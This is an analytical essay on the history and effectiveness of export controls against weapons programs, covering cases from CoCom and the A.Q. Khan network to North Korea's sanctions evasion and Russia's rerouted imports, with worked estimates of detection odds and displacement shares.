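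These transducers are above the limit, so the company applies for a licence and states the model, quantity, buyer, final user and purpose. The buyer supplies an end-user certificate, a signed statement that names the final user and promises not to resell the goods without permission. Officials check the names against lists of suspect companies and consult intelligence agencies. If the order looks doubtful, they may ask embassy staff to visit the address. At the port, customs officers mostly compare the shipping papers with the licence.

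Goods below the limit fall only under the catch-all rule, which applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that they are for a weapons program.

All of these checks depend on what the buyer declares. The performance limit works only if the description is accurate, and the certificate works only if the named user is the real one. The catch-all rule works only if the exporter learns something suspicious, which a careful buyer will try to prevent. *Challenges With Implementing Proliferation Financing Controls* (Kassenova, 2018) describes buyers who misstate what a product is, enter the wrong customs code or order equipment slightly below the limit. A risk manager at a major bank told Kassenova, "We only catch the dumb ones," though banks, the subject of her paper, see even less of a shipment than customs officers do.

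The transducer example is close to a real case. From 2007 to 2012, staff in the Shanghai office of MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company, helped obtain American licences in the names of Chinese firms that were not the real customers. The licences were genuine, like the passports in false names that a covert program can issue to its staff. The cover photograph of Spector's study, taken when Iran's president toured the enrichment plant at Natanz, shows an American transducer. Spector puts the number of illegally acquired ones there at more than 1,000.

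### CoCom and the Toshiba machines

The United States and its allies tried joint licensing on a large scale during the Cold War. In 1949 they set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and later from China. It eventually had 17 members, who agreed on common lists and could veto each other's requests for exceptions. Unlike the members of most later arrangements, CoCom's members made nearly all the world's advanced machine tools and electronics, so a Soviet buyer refused by one of them could not easily find another legal supplier.

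Each government still had to check its own exporters. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers to control them. CoCom barred machines that could cut along more than two axes at once, so the companies told their governments the equipment was a simpler kind. A Leningrad shipyard had all four machines by 1984.

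Licensing officers in Japan and Norway didn't notice the violation. An employee of the trading company that had helped arrange the sale reported it to CoCom in late 1985. Toshiba Machine denied it, Japan's trade ministry accepted the denial, and the scandal became public only in 1987. The US Congress then imposed three years of trade penalties on Toshiba Machine and its Norwegian partner.

The damage from the sale is disputed. Navies find submarines by listening for them, and a smoother propeller makes less noise. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, but the submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived, partly because John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, had revealed how easily the US Navy could track them. The machines may mainly have helped the shipyard make good propellers faster.

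### How Pakistan bought a centrifuge plant in pieces

CoCom's controls covered communist countries, so they did not apply to Pakistan, which was friendly to the West. In the mid-1970s, few officials expected a country to buy bomb-making equipment one part at a time.

Pakistan wanted gas centrifuges, which are tubes that spin uranium gas at very high speed. The spinning makes the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in the lighter uranium that a bomb needs. One centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant connects hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next.

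Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned about centrifuges in the Netherlands. From 1972 he worked for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German uranium enrichment company, and translated secret design documents. His questions made colleagues suspicious, and his employer moved him to other work in October 1975. That December he went to Pakistan and did not return. He took with him centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that made the parts. Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economics minister, said in 2005 that the security service had wanted to arrest Khan but that the CIA had asked it to let him go and monitor him. If Lubbers was right, the agencies chose to watch Khan rather than stop him, and they did not use what they learned in time.

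Governments controlled exports of complete enrichment plants and finished centrifuges, so Khan bought the parts. A Dutch firm delivered more than 6,000 tubes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy suitable for a centrifuge's spinning rotor. The Dutch government objected, but the company answered that unfinished tubes needed no licence. Swiss firms sold valves and gas-handling equipment that were not on Switzerland's export control list either.

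In 1978 Pakistani agents bought about 30 inverters, which supply the high-frequency current for centrifuge motors, from a British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric, saying the equipment was for a textile mill. After a member of parliament asked about the sale, Britain began to require licences for inverters, so the agents ordered electronic components in North America to assemble inverters in Pakistan. Canadian police seized one shipment in 1980, but earlier ones had reportedly got through.

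As suppliers grew warier of Pakistan, Khan bought through other companies. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, his network used delivery addresses that hid the final destination, mislabelled many items and sent some in diplomatic bags. Khan told an Egyptian newspaper in 1999 that front companies in Japan, Singapore and elsewhere had bought equipment for him at a commission of 15% to 25% (quoted in Albright, 2001, *Preventing Illegal Exports*). At the higher rate, a machine worth $1 million would have cost Pakistan $1.25 million, which would hardly deter a government that wanted a bomb.

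By the mid-1980s Pakistan could enrich uranium for weapons, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The controls probably delayed the program, though nobody has shown by how much. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) calls the American effort to stop or slow the program "half-hearted", because Cold War priorities came first. Washington needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan during the 1980s. Western licensing also had no control over China, which gave Pakistan nuclear material, expertise and the complete design of a tested weapon, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Hearing on “China’s Nuclear Forces”*.

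Pakistan has kept buying for its nuclear and missile programs. The American catch-all rule still covers them, according to BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau. In October 2024 the department added 26 companies and other entities, mostly in Pakistan, China and the United Arab Emirates, to its trade blacklist, according to AFP's *US imposes curbs on firms over support of Pakistan, Iran weapons programs* (2024). Some of them had supplied Iran or Russia rather than Pakistan.

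Such lists lag behind the buyers. C4ADS's *Trick of the Trade* (2020) used trade data to identify 46 entities at high risk of buying illicitly for Pakistan's nuclear program, beyond the more than 100 that governments had already listed. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* attributes the lag to controls that ignore how buyers adapt, so officials respond to each new trick after it has worked.

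### From buyer to seller

Khan later turned the network from importing to exporting. According to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006), Iran became his first major customer in 1987. Iran bought designs and sample centrifuges, and in 1994 and 1995 it bought two containers of the P1, an older model that Pakistan no longer wanted. Khan also sold to North Korea. In October 1990 an intermediary offered Iraq a bomb design. Iraqi officials suspected a sting operation and asked for a sample first, but none arrived before the Gulf War.

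Libya placed the largest order, for 10,000 of the more advanced P2 centrifuges. Each P2 has about 100 different components, so the network needed around a million parts, which it decided to make outside Pakistan. A factory in Malaysia produced aluminium components, workshops in Turkey worked on motors and electronics, and a South African firm built the piping that carries uranium gas into and out of the machines. Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law at the time, and the factory's managers said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The network also sent Libya machine tools from Europe, mostly through Dubai, so that it could later make its own centrifuges. Many of these tools were good enough for the job but were not on the dual-use lists, and they came with detailed manufacturing instructions.

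This moved purchasing to new places, people and methods at once. If a part came from Malaysia, a licensing officer in Germany had no export to review. Braun and Chyba call such trade among less developed states second-tier proliferation, and regard it as a strong challenge to any policy based on restricting supply.

Intelligence services could track people instead of goods. American agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s and knew by the late 1990s that he had probably helped Iran and North Korea, but Pakistan denied it and the United States would not or could not show enough of its evidence. The CIA reportedly recruited Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who helped run the Malaysian production. In early October 2003, American and British intelligence, with German and Italian cooperation, had the German-registered ship BBC China diverted to Italy on its way from Dubai to Libya. Searchers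 found containers of centrifuge parts on board. Libya, which had already begun secret talks with Britain and the United States, gave up its weapons programs that December. Khan confessed in February 2004.

The tip identified a ship and its cargo, which no end-user certificate would have done. But it came 16 years after the first sale to Iran, and the network had kept selling while the agencies waited. Albright and Hinderstein also record that Libya had received no maraging steel rotors for the 10,000 machines. Governments closely controlled this steel by then, so the rotors may have been the part that took the network longest to obtain, though it may simply have left the hardest part until last.

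### Iraq before and after the inspectors came

Iraq's purchasing in the 1980s resembled Pakistan's. In 1987 Iraq gave H&H Metalform, a German firm of seven people with annual sales of about 1 million marks, a contract for machines worth 27.4 million marks. Banks would not lend H&H the money to build them, so an Iraqi company lent it 5.5 million marks in return for half the firm. H&H later agreed to supply a machine for making centrifuge rotors. Albright describes this as a deliberate way of recruiting suppliers, who found it harder to refuse a questionable order once they depended on Iraqi money. Such dependence also undermines the catch-all rule, which relies on exporters to report their suspicions.

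Fear of exposure restrained Iraq at least once. Two German companies offered it a foundry for about $120 million, supposedly for melting tungsten but really for shaping the uranium core of a bomb. The companies told the Iraqi negotiators that they knew the purpose was not peaceful and suggested cover stories. The negotiators wondered whether the firms were working for Western intelligence. Iraq declined the bid after hearing that its own cover story had not worked.

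The UN embargoed almost all trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The embargo stopped the delivery of a Swiss machine for making carbon-fibre rotors. After the war, the Security Council sent inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN commission to find and destroy Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA team obtained Iraq's account of its purchases and checked it against the records of suppliers, customs services and intelligence agencies.

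From 1996, both Iraq and the exporting country had to notify the UN of dual-use shipments, and inspectors could visit the factory that received a machine to check that it was there and see what it was making. This solved the main weakness of licensing, because inspectors no longer had to take the buyer's word. Iraq's legal oil income also went into a UN-controlled account, though smuggled oil paid for other purchases.

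The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, concluded that the country had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had since become less and less able to restart it. Import controls were only part of the reason. Bombing had also destroyed factories, inspectors had dismantled equipment, and Saddam Hussein wanted the embargo lifted.

Iraq's missile engineers kept buying abroad, and whether they kept what they bought depended on whether inspectors were present. In 1995 Jordan seized a shipment of Russian missile gyroscopes bound for Baghdad, and divers working with the inspectors recovered others from the Tigris. The inspectors left in December 1998. When they returned in late 2002, they found that Iraq had illegally imported about 380 rocket engines while they were away. The inspectors were still destroying the missiles that used those engines when the war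 began.

The controls also led to a false alarm. In 2001 the CIA had a shipment of aluminium tubes stopped in Jordan and judged that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. The American government used the tubes to argue for war, although IAEA inspectors had examined Iraq's records and factories and concluded that they were for artillery rockets. The Iraq Survey Group later agreed with the inspectors. Officials who intercept a dual-use item learn what somebody ordered, but they still need other evidence of its purpose.

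### The Condor II

Argentina began the Condor II in the 1980s with money and help from Egypt and Iraq. The missile was meant to carry a warhead of about 500 kilograms over a distance of roughly 1,000 kilometres. The partners could not design its motors and guidance alone, so they relied on Consen, a group of European companies that supplied engineers, equipment and technology.

In 1987 seven Western governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, a common policy of refusing exports for missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The suppliers' governments began to look into Consen. In 1988 American customs agents arrested Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born rocket engineer in California, for trying to send Egypt a carbon material used in rocket nozzles and warheads. Egypt withdrew from the Condor II project the following year. Argentina's new president, Carlos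 Menem, wanted American goodwill and help with his country's debts, and he cancelled the missile over the objections of his air force. Iraq kept working on its own version until the Gulf War, but no Condor II had flown by the time UN inspectors destroyed Iraq's factories after the war.

Of the three countries, only Argentina gave up long-range missiles. Egypt continued to work on Scuds with North Korean help, and Iraq had meanwhile extended the range of its own Scuds to reach Tehran. This was still a loss for Egypt and Iraq, which ended up with an older, less accurate missile instead of a modern solid-fuel one.

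Khan could divide his purchases for Pakistan's nuclear program among dozens of small suppliers, but the partners in the Condor II missile program depended on one group of firms that European governments could investigate. For Argentina and Egypt, the missile was also not worth a quarrel with Washington. Pakistan, however, had lost a war to India in 1971 and seen India test a nuclear device in 1974, and for most of the 1980s Pakistan and the United States needed each other equally.

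Missile controls also had less effect on sellers outside the regime. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* says the controls restrained Western exporters but warns that stricter enforcement would mainly raise the profits of suppliers in Russia, North Korea and China. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, likewise found the trade from these three countries largely unaffected, although controls sometimes delayed buyers or raised their costs.

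### Can a country simply build its own centrifuges?

A more basic objection is that a country can do without controlled imports. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014), a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues that nearly every state could now build a simple centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or any material that governments can control. Kemp bases this on the history of centrifuge work in some twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a review of the article, that thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help.

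The best evidence on how long centrifuges take to build comes from an American experiment. In about 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission paid Union Carbide, a chemical company, to find out how hard the new machines were to make. By Kemp's account, a team of no more than 15 people took 15 months to master the design, make all the parts in-house and run a working cascade. The team had the support of American industry and could draw on the work of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had helped to develop the design as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, and its laboratory cascade was far smaller than a plant that enriches uranium for bombs.

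Union Carbide also estimated how long other countries would need to produce highly enriched uranium, and revised its estimates in 1964. The National Security Archive published both sets of estimates.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with such knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
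| Intermediate, such as Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Egypt | 8 years, with outside help | Could not do it | 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

According to the 1964 figures, keeping American knowledge secret would delay a country by two or three years, or prevent it from building centrifuges at all if it had little industry. Kemp argues that almost no countries are still in that last group. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary machine tools improved. He thinks the remaining difficulty is managing a research program, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose own institutions held them back.

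Albright and colleagues study much the same history and emphasise how much the programs bought. Both findings can be true, since a country may buy what it could have made. But many of the countries that Kemp found had built centrifuges independently were advanced economies such as Italy and Sweden, which never went on to make bombs, while Pakistan, Iran, Libya and Iraq all sought centrifuge technology abroad. They presumably expected to save time. Iran didn't obviously save any, because it obtained its first designs in 1987 and ran its first sizeable cascade about 19 years later, in 2006. Union Carbide had estimated that a non-industrial country with help would need nine years. Export controls or poor management could have caused the delay, and Kemp accepts that controls can make the effects of poor management worse.

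He also accepts, as Jenkins notes, that controls force a program to spend time solving problems for itself and can keep it from building high-performance machines. The second effect can be large, because a program with weaker centrifuges needs more of them. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Libya's 10,000 P2 centrifuges could have made enough uranium for more than ten bombs a year, or about one a year for every 1,000 machines. If a simpler centrifuge did a tenth as much work, a program would need 10,000 machines to make one bomb a year, and would have ten times as many rotors to make and maintain.

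Imported parts can also fail, sometimes because someone has tampered with them. Iran's nuclear chief said in 2007 that imported power supplies had failed and wrecked about 50 centrifuges at Natanz, and that someone had manipulated the equipment.

Buying abroad gives other governments more chances to discover a program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each foreign order has a 3% chance of alerting somebody and that the orders are independent. For a program that places 40 orders, the chance of at least one discovery is

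1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 70%

If the program makes most of the parts at home and places only 10 orders, the chance falls to

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

Controls that delay a program may also make it harder to find. A small centrifuge plant is easy to hide, partly because it needs little power. Union Carbide estimated that one would need about four megawatts, compared with hundreds or more for the older enrichment method.

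Uncovering a purchasing network can also take many years. The Wisconsin Project describes a network that, from 2007 onwards, bought thousands of American dual-use items for makers of Iranian missile electronics and drone parts. Its full extent became known only in January 2024.

Albright and colleagues recommend that governments keep watch lists of goods that look harmless separately but suspicious in combination, and that companies report odd enquiries even when they refuse the order. This would make controls more useful as a source of warnings, whether or not they block the sale. Kemp would put more effort into reducing states' reasons for wanting the bomb. He does not propose abolishing controls, so they disagree mostly about how long controls delay a program. Controls probably cause little delay in a country with a competent engineering industry and several years' delay in one without.

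### Stopping ships at sea

A warning helps only if someone has the legal power to act on it. In December 2002, Spanish marines boarded the So San, a freighter in the Arabian Sea, and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles hidden under bags of cement. No law forbade the sale of the missiles to Yemen, so the United States let the ship continue.

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative the following May. Member governments promise to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related goods where their existing laws allow it, and they hold joint exercises. The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or staff. More than 100 states have endorsed it, but China, Iran and Pakistan have not.

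On the high seas, a warship normally needs consent from a merchant ship's country of registration before boarding it. The United States therefore signed boarding agreements with 11 countries, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the world's largest ship registries. An American officer who suspects a Liberian ship can ask Liberia for permission to board, and may board if Liberia does not answer within two hours of acknowledging the request. Without such an agreement, the ship might reach port before diplomats found the right official to ask.

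The initiative's results are hard to judge because governments rarely publish them. A senior American official said in 2006 that the United States and its partners had prevented transfers about two dozen times in a year, but he gave few details. The Government Accountability Office found in 2008 that American agencies had no proper measures of the initiative's results. Officials have often cited the BBC China interception as a success, though others involved said the operation had begun separately and would have gone ahead without the initiative.

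The clearest public use of a boarding agreement was in 2011, when an American destroyer followed the M/V Light, a Belize-registered ship that the United States suspected of carrying North Korean missile technology to Myanmar. Belize gave permission to board, but the crew refused, and the navy did not use force. The ship returned to North Korea with its cargo uninspected.

The agreements don't cover aircraft or ships that fly the flag of an unwilling state. Officials also need to know which container to open, because a ship may carry thousands whose papers describe something harmless. Even with an informant inside the network, the searchers of the BBC China missed a container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004.

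## How much still gets through when a state is almost sealed off?

Inspectors searching a ship have to find one container among thousands because the rest of a country's trade continues. In two recent cases, much of that trade stopped. North Korea closed its own borders in January 2020 and kept them mostly shut until 2023, but it launched more missiles in 2022 than in any earlier year. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies stopped selling Russia electronics and machinery with military uses. Russia still imported nearly as much, by value, of the goods it needs for weapons, though it paid far more for them.

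### North Korea behind a closed border

North Korea shut its border with China on 21 January 2020 to keep out COVID-19, and rail yards and customs areas there fell idle, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute. China accounts for more than 90% of North Korea's reported trade, according to *China North Korea Strategic Rift* (2022), a paper from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. Trade between the two countries fell by 81% in 2020, based on Chinese customs data reported in NK News' *Trade between China and North Korea plummeted by 81% in 2020*. In November 2020 it came to only $1.27 million, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Frozen North Korea-China Trade... Record Low for Two Consecutive Months*. China's exports to North Korea alone had averaged more than $200 million a month in 2019.

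| Year | North Korea's recorded trade | Missiles launched |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.24 billion | 20 |
| 2020 | $0.86 billion | at least 9 |
| 2021 | $0.71 billion | 10 |
| 2022 | about $1.59 billion | 76 |
| 2023 | $2.77 billion | at least 36 |
| 2024 | $2.70 billion | at least 30 |

The trade figures up to 2023 come from KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, as reported in The Korea Times' *North Korea's trade down 73.4 percent in 2020* (2021) and two Asia Business Daily articles, *North Korea's Foreign Trade Shrinks... $713 Million, Down 17% Last Year* and the later *Last Year North Korea's Trade Volume 3.8 Trillion Won*. The 2022 figure is calculated from the 74.6% rise KOTRA reported for 2023. By 2025 trade had reached $3.13 billion, almost its level before the closure, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Effect of North Korea-Russia Economic Cooperation" North Korean Economy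 Sees 3% Growth*.

The launch counts up to 2022 come from CSIS's *North Korea missile launches 1984 present* and exclude 23 anti-aircraft missiles that North Korea fired on a single day. Later counts come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), which warns that its 2023 figure is probably too low because North Korea often fires several missiles at once. Some of the apparent fall after 2022 may therefore be due to a change in how launches were counted.

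Launch counts are a weak measure of the closure's effect because the government decides how many missiles to fire. CSIS lists no launches in 2018, when the border was open and Kim Jong-un was negotiating with President Trump. Most of the 2022 launches were military drills, according to *Tracking North Korea's Missile Development Program*. Drills use missiles that have already been built, so that year's record number of launches doesn't show that factories were getting everything they needed.

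New designs are better evidence. In January 2021, a year into the closure, the ruling party adopted a five-year weapons plan that included a solid-fuel intercontinental missile, which crews can launch with less preparation than a liquid-fuel one. North Korea first flew such a missile, the Hwasong-18, in April 2023. It had plainly kept developing weapons while its trade was at its lowest and hardly anyone could enter or leave.

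One explanation is that a mature program needs few border crossings. *Tracking North Korea's Missile Development Program* suggests that North Korea relied on its own minerals and on know-how built up over decades. By 2020 its engineers had long since learned what Soviet designers could have taught them in 1992.

The program may also have drawn on stockpiled parts. A missile that flew in 2022 could contain chips that a buyer had shipped to Pyongyang in 2018. If the program had three years of parts in its warehouses, a closure of about three years would not have delayed it, though a much longer one might have.

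Some traffic also continued. Oil was North Korea's largest import in 2021, at about $379 million, nearly twice the previous year's value, according to The Korea Times (2022). That was 60% of all recorded imports, and imports of everything else fell by more than half. Freight trains from China started running again in January 2022, though with interruptions. If the missile program needed $50 million of foreign goods a year, that would have been 1.5% of the country's trade in 2019 and 7% in 2021, so its needs could have fit easily within even the worst year's trade.

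North Korea's border closure is limited evidence about foreign restrictions, because North Korea chose what to let in and had good reason to make exceptions for its weapons factories. A foreign government would try to block exactly those goods while letting food and medicine through. The closure is better evidence about restrictions on travel, since it suggests that an experienced program can continue for several years with almost no foreign visits.

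### Cargo inspection and transfers at sea

The UN Security Council has tried to cut off North Korea's trade. Resolution 2270 of March 2016 requires every state to inspect all cargo on its territory going to or from North Korea, whether or not it looks suspicious. In 2017 the Council banned the country's coal exports, capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year and forbade ships to transfer goods to or from North Korean vessels at sea.

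The last ban targeted a simple way around port inspections. A tanker leaves port with papers listing another destination, meets a North Korean ship in open water and pumps its cargo across. Either ship may switch off the transponder that broadcasts its position, or broadcast another ship's identity. Port inspections don't stop this because officials at the first port see an ordinary cargo and those at the next port work for North Korea.

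South Korea's intelligence service estimates that in 2025 North Korea imported over 3.5 million barrels of refined oil from China and Russia, more than seven times the permitted amount, and exported about 1.5 million tons of coal (The Korea Times, *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions*, 2026). North Korea has recently tried to sell more coal by labelling it as Russian (The Korea Times, 2026). An opposition lawmaker released these estimates while criticising his government for imposing no new sanctions, so he had a motive to choose alarming figures.

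The coal estimate is less alarming when compared with the trade before the ban. China alone imported about 22 million tons of North Korean coal in 2016. If the intelligence service is right, the ban and its enforcement have cut the trade by more than 90%. Coal is bulky and cheap, and a large ship full of it is hard to hide from satellites. Indonesia detained one such ship, the Wise Honest, in 2018 with about 25,000 tons on board, and the United States later seized it. North Korea would need 60 voyages by ships carrying that much to export 1.5 million tons. Guidance chips are much easier to hide, because a year's supply would fit in a few suitcases.

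Oil has been harder to restrict because China and Russia are willing to supply it. Both voted for the cap on oil but can veto any penalty for breaking it.

### From work crews abroad to jobs over the internet

North Korea also earns foreign money by sending workers abroad. In December 2017, Resolution 2397 ordered all UN members to send home within two years any North Koreans earning income on their territory. North Korea closed its border a month after the deadline, so many workers could not return even if their host countries wanted them to leave.

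Most of what outsiders now know about these workers comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned the state between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. China hosts 20,000 to 70,000 of them and Russia 15,000 to 30,000.

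These ranges are too wide to show whether the order to send workers home had any effect. A common estimate before 2017 was about 100,000 workers abroad. Compared with that estimate, MSMT's range allows for anything from no change to a fall of almost two-thirds. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gives only the top figure, rounded to 100,000.

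Between 10,000 and 20,000 workers in China went home from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. Russia admits many workers on student visas, so checks on travel documents miss them, much as they miss someone with a genuine passport in a false name.

Computer programmers are the highest earners among these workers, and many of them work for companies in countries they have never entered. In a typical scheme, a programmer in the Chinese city of Shenyang applies for a remote job under the name of a real or invented American. The employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper keeps it switched on and connected. The programmer controls the laptop from China, without ever going through a visa check, and the helper passes on his salary.

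MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that these workers earned North Korea $350 million to $800 million in 2024, a little less than in 2023. U.S. Treasury officials cited "nearly $800 million", the top of that range, when they announced sanctions on six people and two organisations involved in such schemes.

MSMT's income figures are hard to reconcile with its other numbers. In early 2025 it counted between 1,000 and 2,000 of these workers abroad and between 450 and 1,200 in North Korea, and it gives average earnings of $10,000 a month for those abroad and possibly about the same for those at home. Multiplying these gives:

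1,450 workers × $10,000 × 12 ≈ $174 million a year at the lowest

3,200 workers × $10,000 × 12 ≈ $384 million a year at the highest

Only the top of this range reaches the low end of MSMT's estimate. MSMT calls its headcount conservative, so there may be many more workers than it counted. A UN panel estimated in 2023 that 3,000 to 10,000 were abroad. A few very high earners could also raise the total, since some bring in $100,000 a month.

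The organisations that run the teams, including the atomic energy ministry and the munitions department, spend this money on construction projects and consumer goods as well as weapons. The workers may keep as little as 5% to 10%.

#### Did sanctions push the work online?

CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* argues that North Korea came to rely more on disguised programmers as UN sanctions cut into its older sources of foreign money. If so, the restrictions moved some activity from travel to online work. This is probably partly right, but the pandemic also led companies everywhere to hire people they had never met, and North Korea might have taken advantage of that even without sanctions.

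Many of the programmers still work abroad. One government estimated that in 2021 1,000 of them, or a quarter, were in North Korea and 3,000 were abroad. MSMT's figures for early 2025 put the share in North Korea between 18% and 55%. Teams in China have more reliable internet and easier access to banks and helpers. Those in North Korea depend more on foreign helpers to find jobs and move money, so MSMT considers their schemes easier to disrupt.

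Prosecutors have concentrated on the helpers, partly because they are easier to arrest. In December 2024 the United States charged 14 North Koreans with earning at least $88 million through remote jobs, but it is unlikely to arrest them. Christina Chapman, who kept laptops running at her home in Arizona for workers placed at more than 300 companies, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. A few sentences like that may well deter people who were only looking for easy work from home.

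38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) criticizes MSMT for treating the programmers as a branch of North Korea's hacking units, although many mainly earn salaries. The two groups do overlap. Programmers probably stole $62.5 million in cryptocurrency from an online game called Munchables in 2024, but then struggled to move the money. 38 North also found that MSMT lists many laundering methods without showing how they connect, which leaves governments unsure which helper or bank to go after first.

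Hacking brings in more than either kind of labour. North Korea stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to an American estimate in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Its recorded exports of goods that year were worth $470 million. Hackers lose part of what they steal when they convert it to cash, but they can still bring in far more than the country's legal exports do, without anyone crossing a border.

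### What ended with the UN panel

Until 2024 the Security Council had a panel of experts on North Korea, which reported twice a year on how well states were applying the sanctions. Its members included a Russian and a Chinese national. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, and its mandate ran out on 30 April.

The 11 governments set up MSMT that October to fill the gap. Its first report, in May 2025, found that North Korea had sent Russia arms and troops and received fuel and weapons in return, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. The report on hacking and programmers followed in October 2025, and the one on overseas labour in September 2026.

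MSMT can publish things that Russian or Chinese panel members might have blocked. But it has no mandate from the Council, and some Council members seem to give its findings less weight for that reason, according to the *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Many of its footnotes identify the source only as a participating state, so outsiders cannot check the information. It warned 35 countries before publishing its labour report and included any new information they sent back. Its members still want the old panel restored, according to FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*.

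Exposure has had little effect on the governments that matter most. In 2024 a member state told China about four teams of North Korean programmers working there, and China has not indicated that it acted. Several governments raised concerns about Huione Pay, a Cambodian payment company that had handled North Korean money. Cambodia's central bank then declined to renew the company's licence, but Huione Pay kept operating.

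In late October 2026, the 11 governments and the EU again called for the sanctions to continue. North Korea replied that pressure would not change its position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). In April, the head of the IAEA had put North Korea's arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads and said the country had probably built another enrichment plant.

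### How Russia's imports found new routes

Russia is much harder to seal off than North Korea. It can pay well, and it shares a customs union with Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, so a lorry can drive from Kazakhstan into Russia without a routine customs check. Western governments therefore concentrated on a list of about 50 customs categories covering the goods that Russia's weapons factories need most, such as chips, radio parts and bearings. Analysts often call these battlefield goods.

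*The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), by the economists Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, examines the first months of rerouting. It compares, product by product, exports from the EU, Britain and the United States to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan before and after the sanctions. These exports rose sharply, especially for goods that Western companies could no longer sell to Russia. Local demand is unlikely to have grown for precisely those goods, so much of the increase probably went on to Russia. The increase was still small compared with the fall in direct sales to Russia.

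Some goods never reached the country listed on their papers. The Financial Times reported in May 2023 that the EU had shipped about $2 billion in controlled goods to the same three countries, but only about half had arrived. The rest had presumably gone straight to Russia.

Turkey and the United Arab Emirates also became suppliers. The Financial Times reported that Turkey exported $158 million of high-priority goods to Russia and five of its neighbours in the first nine months of 2023, three times as much as in the same period of 2022. An analysis of Russian customs data by the Free Russia Foundation, an opposition group in exile, found that chip exports from the Emirates to Russia rose about fifteenfold in 2022, to roughly $24 million. These growth rates are misleading because both countries had sold Russia very little before.

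China supplied 32% of Russia's imports of high-priority goods in 2021 and 89% in 2023, according to Nathaniel Sher's *Behind the Scenes* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Some of these goods were Chinese products, and others were Western-branded parts that Chinese traders resold.

*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by the Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions experts, found that Russia imported $8.77 billion of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than in a comparable period before the full sanctions. The figures come from records of individual Russian imports.

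#### A displacement share for battlefield goods

These two studies allow a rough estimate of the displacement share, which is the rise in other channels divided by the fall in the restricted one. If Russia's imports of battlefield goods before the sanctions are set at 100, China supplied 32 and everyone else 68. After the sanctions, the total was 90, of which China supplied 89%, or about 80, and everyone else about 10.

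rise in supply from China = 80 − 32 = 48

fall in supply from everyone else = 68 − 10 = 58

displacement share = 48 ÷ 58 ≈ 83%

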